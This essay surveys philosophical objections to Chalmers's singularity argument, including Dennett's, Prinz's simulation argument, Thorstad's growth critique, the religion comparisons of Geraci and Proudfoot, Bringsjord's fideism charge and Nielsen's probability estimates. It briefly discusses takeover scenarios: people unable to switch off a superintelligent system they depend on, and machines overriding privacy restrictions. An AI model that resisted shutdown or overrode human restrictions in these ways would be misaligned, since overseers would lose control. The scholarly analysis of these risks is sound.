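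According to Chalmers, Dennett made only one concrete objection to the argument for a singularity, which was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centered on humans that it distorts what it measures. This challenges an assumption behind all of the argument's three premises, that one can compare the intelligence of different systems. Pigliucci had raised a similar doubt. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter.

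Chalmers gave a fuller answer in his 2010 paper, where he restates the argument without mentioning intelligence, so that it doesn't depend on a general measure of intelligence. Let G be an ability that machines can use to build machines with more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible example, because a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and suppose a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, both abilities will explode.

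The restated argument avoids Dennett's objection but adds the assumption that certain abilities improve together. Chalmers admitted that a machine might become vastly better at programming without becoming better at solving social problems or waging war. He thought enough abilities would improve together for the result to be interesting, but he called the extent of this an open question. A system that excelled only at programming would be much less dangerous than one also good at planning and persuasion.

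Dennett mainly objected that the subject wasn't worth the time. He called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime, in spite of its air of cautious foresight" (quoted in Goebel 2024, *Dualism (5)*). He thought it drew attention from an existing threat, people's dependence on the internet. If it crashed, he asked, how would banks conduct transactions, or oil companies get fuel to their distributors? This distraction argument is about priorities. It doesn't contest any of Chalmers's premises or address either thesis about goals.

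Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if other topics are more important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He conceded that their thinking might not improve the outcome but argued that nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of the thinking.

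This is a convincing case for a small effort, but it doesn't show how large the effort should become. The hundred people might find that nothing useful can be done yet, which would leave little reason to hire a thousand more. Dennett would need to show that the hundred were taking attention away from the internet, and that the internet deserved it more. Goebel agrees with Dennett about the singularity but thinks Dennett overstates the danger of an internet crash. He thinks the global internet would be very hard to bring down, and that people depend on the electric grid in much the same way.

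Dennett's examples also weaken Pigliucci's advice to pull the plug. If hospitals, banks and governments can't function without the internet, they would be very reluctant to switch it off even when they knew it was doing harm. They might be just as reluctant to switch off a superintelligent system they had come to depend on, even if it made no attempt to persuade them to leave it on.

Dennett remained dismissive, and in 2015 he listed Chalmers among the "illustrious converts" to what he called an urban legend, in Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*

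### Prinz and the simulated world

*Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, a commentary by the philosopher of mind Jesse Prinz (2012), summarized the case for premises 1 and 2. According to Chalmers, Prinz then used Bostrom's simulation argument to conclude that humanity would be destroyed before it could build a superintelligence. Bostrom's argument concerns computer simulations detailed enough to contain conscious people. If one civilization ran 1,000 such simulations, each with as many people as the original world, then 1,000 out of every 1,001 people would be simulated, and someone who didn't know which kind of person they were should bet on being simulated.

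Prinz's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are running many simulations.
2. In that case, people are probably living in one of them.
3. A simulated civilization that reached AI++ would threaten the beings who created it.
4. Those beings will therefore probably destroy humanity before it gets that far.

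Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the simulation argument but doubted its last two steps. He expected superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended and collect statistics at the end, much as scientists do with simulations now. He thought simulated beings would be dangerous mainly if they could influence someone watching them, so the creators of an unwatched simulation would have little reason to destroy it. This reply is as speculative as the argument it answers, but it shows that the simulation's destruction isn't inevitable.

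Prinz also suggested that disease, weapons or damage to the environment might destroy humanity first. Chalmers replied that they might, and that he was happy with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. A catastrophe is a defeater, so all three premises could be true even if Prinz was right. Prinz's objection works only against the claim that superintelligence will certainly come.

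Chalmers classed Prinz as a mild skeptic, but Prinz's simulation argument gives no reason to fear superintelligence less. It requires superintelligent beings to be possible, since they run the simulations, and Prinz predicted that they would kill billions of people to remove a threat to themselves. He therefore relied on behavior much like what the convergence thesis predicts, although he was writing about the creators of this world, not machines that people might build. He also did not contest orthogonality, because the creators he described are both superintelligent and ruthless.

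### Whether the growth would continue

In his reply, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might depend largely on it. Simple arithmetic shows why. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent, the machines pass 100 times their starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

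The explosion can fail even if growth never stops. Suppose the first gain in intelligence is 10%, the second is half of 10%, the third is a third of 10%, and so on. Intelligence then rises without limit, but it takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100 times the starting level. At one generation a second, that is more than a hundred times the present age of the universe. Superintelligence would still come eventually, but premise 3, that it will come soon after AI+, would be false.

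The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised part of this problem in the symposium, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out, because he counted a machine as the next in the series only if it improved on its creator by at least a fixed amount. That answers the logical point, but definitions can't show that each machine could build the next one.

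A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parallel to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. A "superteacher" would surpass all existing teachers. Because training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion." The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. Designing AI may be different, but the example shows that proponents of Good's argument have to explain why.

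Chalmers offered some reasons to expect continued growth in intelligence. In 2010, he wrote that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design, and he compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person who invents nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing is a famous success and the comparison leaves out equally gifted people who designed nothing of the kind. Chalmers also thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. He made a similar point in a later conversation with Dennett, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, where he called all human minds so far "just the tiniest corner of this space of possible minds." That makes a limit near human intelligence unlikely, but even if much greater intelligence is possible, there could still be no quick way to reach it.

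A decade later, the philosopher David Thorstad focused his criticism on growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers's 2010 paper nor Bostrom's 2014 book overcomes the case for skepticism. He contests premise 3 directly, which Pigliucci, Dennett and Prinz had not done in any detail. Given how much Chalmers had left open, this is the most serious philosophical objection to his argument.

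Chalmers had already partly answered objections of this kind in the 2012 reply, by asking readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being might be no wiser than the geniuses, but it would be far more powerful than any human organization. Fast hardware and large numbers of copies might therefore produce something close to superintelligence even if designs stopped improving. A skeptic can reply that speed and numbers are also limited, for example by the supply of energy or the time that physical experiments take.

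If Thorstad is right, people are more likely to have time to notice and correct a dangerous system, so his objection also weakens the claim that control will be hard. It doesn't count against orthogonality or convergence, which could both be true of a machine that took two centuries to become superintelligent.

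## Comparisons with religion: Robert Geraci and Diane Proudfoot

Glenn Zorpette had named his 2008 editorial on the singularity after the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) studied the comparison with religion. He identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI. Geraci (2010) developed the idea at length in a book also called *Apocalyptic AI*, for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life.

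He also calls the beliefs themselves "Apocalyptic AI". Their main texts are two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### What Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci (2010) sets out the parallel in detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. In ancient works such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and establish a new kingdom free of it. Sinful humans could not live there in their present form, so they will receive glorified, angelic bodies. All of this is part of God's plan and is certain to happen.

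For Moravec and Kurzweil, the source of suffering is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. Moravec thought the worst aspect of death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function." In their view, technological evolution takes the place of God's plan and is just as certain. The new kingdom is cyberspace, which people enter by uploading their minds. With enough computing power they will "resurrect" the dead as simulations, and intelligence will then spread across the universe. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also compare the order of events. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is finally destroyed, and Apocalyptic AI promises a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

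Nearly all these writers reject the God of the Bible. Geraci argues that they use biblical themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority, but he doesn't accuse them of hiding this. Kurzweil openly called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

In much of the article, Geraci tries to show how far these ideas had spread. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed through robots.net and other outlets, 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a nanotechnology research bill that became law in 2003, and a 2007 congressional report discussed the singularity. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found, had more than 1,200 applicants for the 40 places in its first graduate program. Geraci also counts the *IEEE Spectrum* issue as evidence, although most of its contributors were skeptical, because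 its editors thought the subject worth debating.

This evidence shows that the ideas had reached people with money and influence, but it is weaker evidence of how many believed them. People can read a book without agreeing with it. Many of those Geraci met at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

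Geraci also claims that these hopes result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition. Resemblance alone can't establish this, because people who had never heard of the Book of Revelation might also want to avoid death and hope that machines could help. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, both natural and manufactured things have sacred power, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots. Geraci presents this as an alternative to the Western story of escape from the body. The comparison suggests that religious background affects what people hope for from robots, but Japan is only one country, and Geraci says that research on it needs considerably more data.

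Geraci did not mean this as a refutation. He wrote that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible," and that their advocates will contribute to policy "regardless of whether a singularity ever occurs." He wanted the public to recognize the religious ideas behind some of the arguments for funding robotics. He came closer to an objection in a later piece, *Engineering Prophecies*, where he wrote that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies," since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he added that Kurzweil and Moravec point to actual technical achievements, which is at least more promising than relying on a vision in the night.

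### Proudfoot on surviving as software

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, was more critical. She wrote *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* for *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. In the chapter, she criticizes "techno-supernaturalism," her term for the fusion of science and religion she finds in Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. She argues that it is "much like supernaturalist religion, philosophically speaking," and has similar difficulties.

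Some of Proudfoot's parallels are close. Saint Anselm wrote that the light in which God dwells was too bright for him to look at directly, and Kurzweil compared contemplating the singularity to squinting at the sun. The twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides promised a bliss after death that no living person could comprehend, and Bostrom's 2008 "Letter from Utopia" described the life of enhanced future beings as "Beyond dreams. Beyond imagination." Proudfoot objects that a promise has little content if nobody who hears it can understand it.

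Her main argument concerns "patternism," Kurzweil's name for the view that a person is a pattern of information, and doesn't depend on these parallels. On this view, a person survives if a computer runs the pattern that was in their brain, and in Moravec's words "the rest is mere jelly." Suppose Ann dies and technicians make two copies of her pattern, one living on the internet and the other in a robot near a distant star. Each copy is Ann, according to patternism, so the two copies are the same person. One person would then be in two places at once, having different experiences in each, which looks like a contradiction.

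Believers could insist that nobody make more than one copy. Proudfoot calls this a practical answer to a logical problem, and Moravec recommended keeping spare copies in case of accidents. Another answer, which draws on Derek Parfit, is that Ann survives *as* each copy without being identical to either. This removes the contradiction, but it means that whatever lives on is not Ann. Parfit thought such a death was about as good as ordinary survival, so some people might accept that outcome.

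Upgrades cause a similar problem. If Ann is a pattern, any change to the pattern seems to replace her with someone else. Tipler requires only that the patterns before and after be close enough. Suppose this means at least 90% must match, and each of two upgrades changes a different 8% of the original. Ann survives the first upgrade, and the person who results survives the second, so Ann should have survived both. But the final pattern differs from the original by 16%, so by Tipler's test she did not survive.

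Proudfoot tries to help the patternist with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. "Ann is the first copy" and "Ann is the second copy" might each be half true, while "the first copy is the second" is false, and no contradiction follows. Someone would still have to explain what it means for an identity to be half true. The philosopher Gareth Evans had also argued that identity can't be indeterminate. If it were indeterminate whether the copy is Ann, the copy would have the property of being indeterminately identical to Ann. Ann doesn't have that property, because she is definitely identical to herself. Things with different properties can't be the same thing, so the copy is not Ann.

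Proudfoot concludes that these problems are "not necessarily unsolvable, but the believer needs a very good answer." That is a fair verdict on a plan to live forever by uploading, but it has no bearing on whether machines could become superintelligent, since a machine can be dangerous without being a continuation of any person. Proudfoot also doubts Kurzweil's dates, but says that even if his technical forecasts were broadly right, they would not by themselves justify the forecast of immortality.

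Proudfoot does think Kurzweil holds his patternism on faith. He concedes that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, which contradicts patternism, yet he still accepts the view. In the same collection, Selmer Bringsjord made the broader charge that belief in the singularity itself is a matter of faith.

### Does the resemblance count against the forecasts?

Proudfoot also suggests a motive. According to terror management theory in psychology, awareness of death can produce crippling fear, and people relieve it by believing in immortality and in powerful, invisible protectors. She writes that the singularity can be seen as a new therapy for the same fear. She adds in a footnote that this does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion.

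The footnote avoids what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is to judge whether a claim is true only by how people came to believe it. If a woman asks engineers to inspect a bridge because she dreamed it was about to fall, and they find cracks, the cracks are a good reason to worry even though the dream was a poor one. Similarly, whether engineers can copy a brain depends on brains and computers, not on what first made Kurzweil want to live forever. Proudfoot (2016) notes in *Heavenly Computation* that when scientists explain religion by natural causes, religious believers likewise reply that findings about a belief's origin don't show whether it is true.

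A more careful critic can avoid the fallacy by asking how far to trust the forecasters. Most people can't check a forecast about AI themselves, so they have to rely on the people who make it. People who badly want something tend to overrate the evidence for it, and few things are more attractive than an end to death and the return of the dead. When forecasters promise exactly what religions have promised, that is some evidence that hope is influencing them, and so a reason to give their word less weight.

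A simple example shows how much less an expert's endorsement counts as evidence when it is motivated by hope. Suppose that 10 of every 100 bold forecasts are true. A careful expert endorses 8 of the 10 true ones and 18 of the 90 false ones. Of these 26 endorsed forecasts, 8 are true, so the expert's endorsement raises the chance that a forecast is true from 10% to about 31%. An expert ruled by hope endorses true and false forecasts at the same rate, say 8 of the 10 and 72 of the 90. Then 8 of the 80 endorsed forecasts are true, and the chance is still 10%. The motive makes the endorsement worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast less likely to be true than it was before the endorsement.

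The charge is therefore a reason to ignore some testimony and look for better evidence. It is strongest against forecasts that depend on personal judgment, as most predicted dates for human-level AI do. It has much less force against an argument whose steps a reader can check, such as the one Chalmers set out in numbered premises. Resemblance to religion is also an unreliable sign that a belief is mistaken. People dreamed of flying long before they could do it, and that wish helped motivate the work that made flight possible.

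### From immortality to catastrophe

Most of what Geraci and Proudfoot describe is a hope. In their overview of the collection, Eden and colleagues separate two ideas that share the name "singularity." One is an intelligence explosion among machines, with consequences "conceivably dire for humanity as we know it." The other is a future in which people use technology to enhance themselves and conquer aging and death. The parallels with religion fit the second much better than they fit Bostrom's and Omohundro's warnings:

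| | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil | The warning about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is wrong now** | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies are limited and die | The argument needs no such complaint |
| **What brings the change** | God, certainly and soon | Technology, certainly and soon | Machines, if people build them, at an unknown date |
| **What happens to people** | They gain glorified bodies | They live on as software | They may lose control or die |
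| **What to do** | Await it with hope | Welcome it | Prevent it |

A fear of death can explain belief in uploading, but it hardly explains the belief that a machine may kill everyone and leave no afterlife. If anything, terror management theory suggests that people would resist that belief. So a critic who discounts warnings because of the motives behind them should also discount dismissals from people who find the warnings unbearable.

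The charge can still count indirectly against the warning, because the same people sometimes held both the hope and the fear. Bostrom is one of Proudfoot's main examples. If a longing for the life he described in "Letter from Utopia" led him to overestimate the chance that superintelligence will ever exist, his estimate of the danger would also be too high. This is a reason to check the first two premises of the case for risk, about whether and when superintelligence will exist, independently of him. Readers can assess orthogonality and convergence with less trust, since they can follow Omohundro's argument about the chess robot without knowing anything about his hopes.

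Geraci does not address either thesis. His article comes closest to discussing the goals of machines when it reports Moravec's assurance that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it. Omohundro's chess robot shows why this is little comfort, since buyers would want a robot with that goal.

Proudfoot, by contrast, accepts something close to orthogonality. Tipler had argued that future machines would feel obliged to resurrect the human dead, because honoring one's parents is a universal moral principle. She replies that this is a human attitude, and that such machines might feel no more obligation to people than people feel to millipedes. Her reply undermines the hope of resurrection but supports the warning that a superintelligence might not care about human beings.

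Proudfoot does not discuss the convergence thesis, though one of her remarks seems to count against it. She says that speculations about the interests and choices of superintelligent machines are as hard to ground as conjectures about God's unexpressed desires. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know what a superintelligence would ultimately want, but the convergence thesis doesn't require that knowledge because it applies to almost any final goal.

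### Later uses of the comparison

Jaron Lanier and Luciano Floridi soon used the language of religion more polemically. Lanier described a new religion, and Floridi described two rival churches. In 2019 Geraci and Robinson wrote that many people were interpreting AI in terms of the end of the world and possible human extinction, and recent critics have made this part of the comparison with religion central.

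One target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Religion News Service quotes the science writer Adam Becker's argument that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem. Who benefits from a belief may be a reason to examine the believers' motives, but a warning that helps a company's sales can still be correct.

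Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, cites Geraci on the dream of escaping the body and then discusses the "doomer" scenario, in which a "quasi-magical entity" outsmarts and destroys humanity. Thelot also mentions a list of predicted dates for the apocalypse. Such a list shows that people predict the end of the world far too readily, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year. It is weaker evidence about whether extinction will ever happen, because nobody would be alive to read the list if one of the predictions had been right.

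## Selmer Bringsjord's charge that belief in the singularity is faith

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, concluded that believers in the singularity lack adequate evidence and are therefore *fideists*, people who hold a belief on faith, without support from argument or evidence. Geraci and Proudfoot had instead compared what the believers hope for with what religions promise. Comparisons between the singularity and religion became common enough to produce a slogan, "the rapture for nerds," which appears in an essay published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies.

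Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made this charge in "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic," a chapter in the 2012 collection edited by Eden and colleagues. An earlier abstract by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, with the same title, was harsher, concluding that nobody should take the belief seriously except as "a religious view of the lowest order."

### The claim and the test

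The chapter concerns one proposition, called S, that computing machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive on Earth in less than a century, or before about 2112, counting from 2012. S doesn't include uploading or immortality. Bringsjord and his co-authors considered a century generous because the forecasts they list are all earlier. Good predicted 2000, Vinge 2005 to 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky 2021 and Kurzweil 2030.

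Their argument has six steps:

1. S is weighty, unseen and temporally removed. It is weighty because it would lead rational people to change their beliefs and behavior, unseen because nobody has observed such a machine, and temporally removed because it lies beyond the immediate future.
2. A belief of this kind can have only three bases. A rationalist has a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. An empiricist has perceived the thing in question, and may have reasoned further from there. A fideist believes with little or no evidence.
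3. The main argument for S comes from Good and Chalmers. It is valid, but its premises are not all probable.
4. So belief in S has no rationalist basis.
5. Nobody has perceived a superintelligent machine, so it has no empiricist basis either.
6. Therefore, people who believe S are fideists.

Bringsjord and his co-authors add that S may still be true.

Bringsjord and his coauthors took the category of weighty and unseen events from the philosophy of religion. Their examples include the Resurrection and the virgin birth. They consider the singularity similar in structure to these events, but don't call it supernatural. The comparison favors religion, because Leibniz, William Paley and, more recently, Richard Swinburne tried to support Christian claims with arguments, and many orthodox believers considered fideism wishful and irrational. The chapter's example of a fideist is Kierkegaard, who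 was willing to embrace even contradictions. Bringsjord and his coauthors accept that such faith may have a place in religion, but not in science and engineering.

Step 6 doesn't quite follow. The chapter defines fideism as the view that one *ought* to believe something despite having little or no evidence, and people whose arguments fail need not hold that view. A mathematician who publishes a faulty proof, for example, hasn't taken a leap of faith. Kurzweil offered charts and Good offered an argument, so both were trying to meet an ordinary standard of evidence. If they failed, they believed something on insufficient grounds, which is still a serious charge but not a specifically religious one.

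### How strict the test is

The chapter grades premises on a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from "certainly false" to "certain." A proposition in the middle is "counterbalanced," meaning a rational person would bet neither for nor against it. The four grades above the middle are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. Most of what people plainly perceive, such as a cup on the table in front of them, is evident.

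Bringsjord and his co-authors are "strong rationalists," who require a proof from premises that are certain for any belief about weighty, unseen and distant events. This is a logician's standard, and in Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord describes his laboratory's work as using logic to capture how reasoning works. In a reply printed with the chapter, Vinge objects that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. He is right about forecasts. Oceanographers do not rely on faith when they expect higher sea levels in 2100, even though nobody can prove the rise from premises that are certain or has seen it happen.

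The chapter would accept a weaker standard from believers in S, "weak rationalism," which requires only that each premise be probable. Even this standard is a poor guide to how likely a conclusion is. Suppose an argument has three premises, and "probable" means more likely than not. If each premise has a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument passes, but the chance that all three are true is only about 22%. If two premises are certain and the last has a chance of exactly 50%, the argument fails, although the chance that all three are true is higher, at 50%. Someone who relied on this second argument would count as a fideist despite having a good deal of evidence. Bringsjord and Bringsjord had defined fideism more narrowly in their abstract, as belief without any evidence or against the evidence.

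### The argument from Good and Chalmers

Chalmers concluded only that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, absent defeaters. The chapter drops both qualifications and treats his conclusion as S. His actual argument doesn't imply S even if every premise is true, since superintelligence could arrive in 300 years. So someone could have other grounds for S even if his argument is flawed, and a lack of good grounds for S doesn't refute Chalmers.

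The chapter concentrates on the premise that people will create human-level AI. It describes a consistent situation in which the premise is false, to show that it isn't certain. A Turing machine is a simple abstract model of a computer that can compute anything an ordinary program can, given enough time and memory. Mathematicians have also defined more powerful machines, which can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on. Suppose that the human mind is one of these more powerful machines, but that AI and the process of building it are both limited to what Turing machines can do. AI could then never reach the human level.

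Chalmers never claimed certainty, so this does little to weaken his argument. The chapter also argues that the story leaves room for reasonable doubt about the premise, but a story must be more than consistent to do that. A defendant may consistently claim that a stranger planted all the evidence, and a jury can still convict if there is no reason to believe the claim. The chapter refers readers to Bringsjord's earlier work for reasons to think that the mind exceeds a Turing machine.

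Michael Anissimov, who wrote the other reply printed with the chapter, finds it hard to see any basis for this view of the mind. He points out that cognitive scientists broadly accept that intelligence consists of algorithms, and that a Turing machine can run any algorithm. Bringsjord could answer that he disputes the first claim, and Anissimov admits that not everyone accepts it. Anissimov also suspects that people who hold such views start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterward. This claim about motives is no more decisive than Proudfoot's remarks about the fear of death.

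Bringsjord and his co-authors also appeal to experience. They wrote in 2012 that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. They also said that no computer could take a mathematical description of a function and write a program to compute it, even when the function was simple enough for an introductory course. Vinge thought the programming task was already feasible. Both examples are now out of date, because language models converse fluently and write programs well beyond an introductory course. Their success doesn't prove S, but it shows that the failures of 2012 were weak evidence about the rest of the century.

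The charge depends on whether the premises are at least probable, and the chapter offers less argument on this point than one would expect. Bringsjord and his coauthors trace the idea of thought as computation back to Aristotle and note that, despite more than two thousand years of work and very fast hardware, machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They concede that "this isn't much of an argument." They do not discuss Chalmers's arguments from brain simulation and evolution for expecting human-level AI.

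### What would greater intelligence be?

Bringsjord and his co-authors thought they had a more principled argument, which was that no one can know that machines more intelligent than people are probable without knowing what the difference in intelligence would be. They had searched the literature for an account of that difference and found none. They did not think speed was enough. People wouldn't be very impressed by aliens who played perfect chess because they could run a known method on faster hardware, and a computer that steered every car on the planet would also be just a fast processor. They wanted to know which functions the more intelligent machine could compute that people could not.

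This demand is too strict. Physicists could tell from Einstein's results that he was exceptional, without knowing what in his brain made him so. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is also based on results, and Chalmers had restated his argument so that it needed no general measure of intelligence. Vinge offers a more concrete answer. He imagines a program that passes a demanding version of the Turing test and then runs much faster. He calls this "weak superhumanity" because he expects superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more.

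Chalmers agrees that speed and intelligence are different, and treats an explosion in one as logically independent of an explosion in the other. But speed can increase in a similar way. He quotes Yudkowsky's example of human-level machines that design processors and double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The times add up to four years, so without physical limits there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

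In a footnote, Bringsjord and his co-authors imagine machines that break through all privacy restrictions on the world's digital data and exploit it, for example to stop crimes before they happen. They grant that this "may in fact even be likely to materialize," but say it involves nothing fundamentally new. A machine that overrode human restrictions in this way could do great harm without new functions, whether or not anyone called it superintelligent.

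### The logical objection

Bringsjord's 2012 commentary on Chalmers, "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle," tries to prove that one of Chalmers's premises is false, whereas the chapter on fideism claims only that S lacks support. As Chalmers summarizes it, the commentary's main argument is that a Turing-level system can never create a system above the Turing level. If superintelligence has to be above that level, ordinary AI can never lead to it, no matter how many generations of machines are built.

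Chalmers replied that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class in this way. If people are Turing-level systems, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, though they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the upper limit of intelligence for that class, so it may also include superintelligent systems.

Chalmers also thought a Turing-level system might be able to build something more powerful than itself. The mathematics rules this out only if the system is limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI that could manipulate physical objects might build a machine that uses those processes, much as people who can't fly can build an airplane.

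Bringsjord's secondary argument was that AI can never match people because people are above the Turing level and AI is restricted to it. He had defended the claim about people elsewhere with arguments from Gödel's theorem, which sets limits on what formal systems can prove. Chalmers thinks those arguments fail. He adds that even if they succeeded, the brain would be using a natural process that Turing machines can't compute, and engineers might use the same process in an artificial system.

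Rapaport (2022) continued the underlying dispute in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of his side of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord. He described AI as the study of whether, and to what extent, cognition is computable. As long as that question is open, it is a reason to be less confident in human-level AI, but not proof that human-level AI is impossible.

### Nielsen's range of probabilities

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had already tried to reason about the subject without either a proof or a leap of faith. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's story into three events. A is the building of computers with at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is that these computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. C, which he calls the Singularity, is a resulting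 transformation that makes the world unrecognizable. Since C requires B and B requires A, the probabilities multiply:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Here p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. For each term, Nielsen gave the widest range he thought a reasonable person could defend and a narrower range for someone more moderate. The last row below uses his figures to calculate the probability of both A and B, which is close to S.

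| | Lowest | Moderate low | Moderate high | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p(A)** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **p(B given A)** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **p(C given B)** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Singularity (A, B and C)** | 0.2% | 1.2% | 51% | 73% |
| **Close to S (A and B)** | 1% | 4% | 64% | 81% |

Nielsen avoided extreme values mainly because people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were 100% certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought that putting p(A) at 0.01 would require a deep insight into human thought and computers that nobody had. A value of 0.99 would ignore the possibility of an unknown obstacle and the chance of a major collapse of civilization, which he put at a few percent or more.

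The lower limit is the weak point, because ignorance alone doesn't make an event moderately likely. Nordmann had made the same complaint about Bostrom. Nobody has a deep insight into whether aliens exist and travel, but that is no reason to give their landing within a century at least a 10% chance. The limit also depends on how many steps we divide an event into. Suppose we split A into discovering how to produce human-level intelligence and then building it, and allow a minimum of 0.1 for each step. The minimum for A is then 0.01, which Nielsen couldn't take seriously.

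A floor of 10% therefore needs positive evidence, such as the existence of brains and the progress of AI research. Nielsen's method is still useful because it requires people to say where they disagree. Someone who gives the singularity a one-in-a-million chance must put at least one of the three terms at 1% or lower, and can then explain why.

### Believing and preparing

Nielsen's figures don't justify certainty that S is true, since even his highest estimate leaves about a 19% chance that it is false. But they illustrate a position that the chapter leaves out, which is to assign S a probability without believing it. Suppose that someone gives A an even chance, and B an even chance if A happens. Both premises are counterbalanced, so a person who believed S on this basis would be a fideist by the chapter's definition. But these odds give S a probability of only 25%. Someone who accepts that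 figure doesn't believe that S will happen, and so is not a fideist, but may still have good reason to prepare for it.

As Roache had argued, an unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough, and preparing for it doesn't require expecting it. If engineers think there is a 4% chance that a dam will burst in the next 50 years and do $1 billion of damage, they believe it will probably hold. A $5 million repair that halves the chance is still worth making, because it prevents $20 million of damage on average.

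Bringsjord and his co-authors say little about such cases. They don't discuss the lower half of Chisholm's scale, where improbable propositions belong, because neither a rationalist nor an empiricist would assent to anything there. They also set aside decision theory in a footnote on Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God even if the evidence is evenly balanced, because the loss from not believing could be infinite. Unlike the wager, preparing for superintelligence doesn't require anyone to adopt a belief, and the stakes need not be infinite. Bringsjord and his co-authors even call Chalmers's discussion of how to prepare for S "level-headed."

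Their charge therefore applies to people who assert that superintelligence will come within a century, and it is fair to those whose evidence is thin. It doesn't apply to the second premise of the case for risk, that superintelligence *may* arrive this century or later. To use the charge against preparation, a critic would have to argue that the probability is very small or that nothing useful can be done yet. Thorstad's later objection about growth is more helpful because it gives a specific reason to lower p(B|A).

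Even if a sudden intelligence explosion is unlikely, there may still be something to prepare for. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism by philosophers, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends as credible the idea that self-improvement could change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

### What the machines would want

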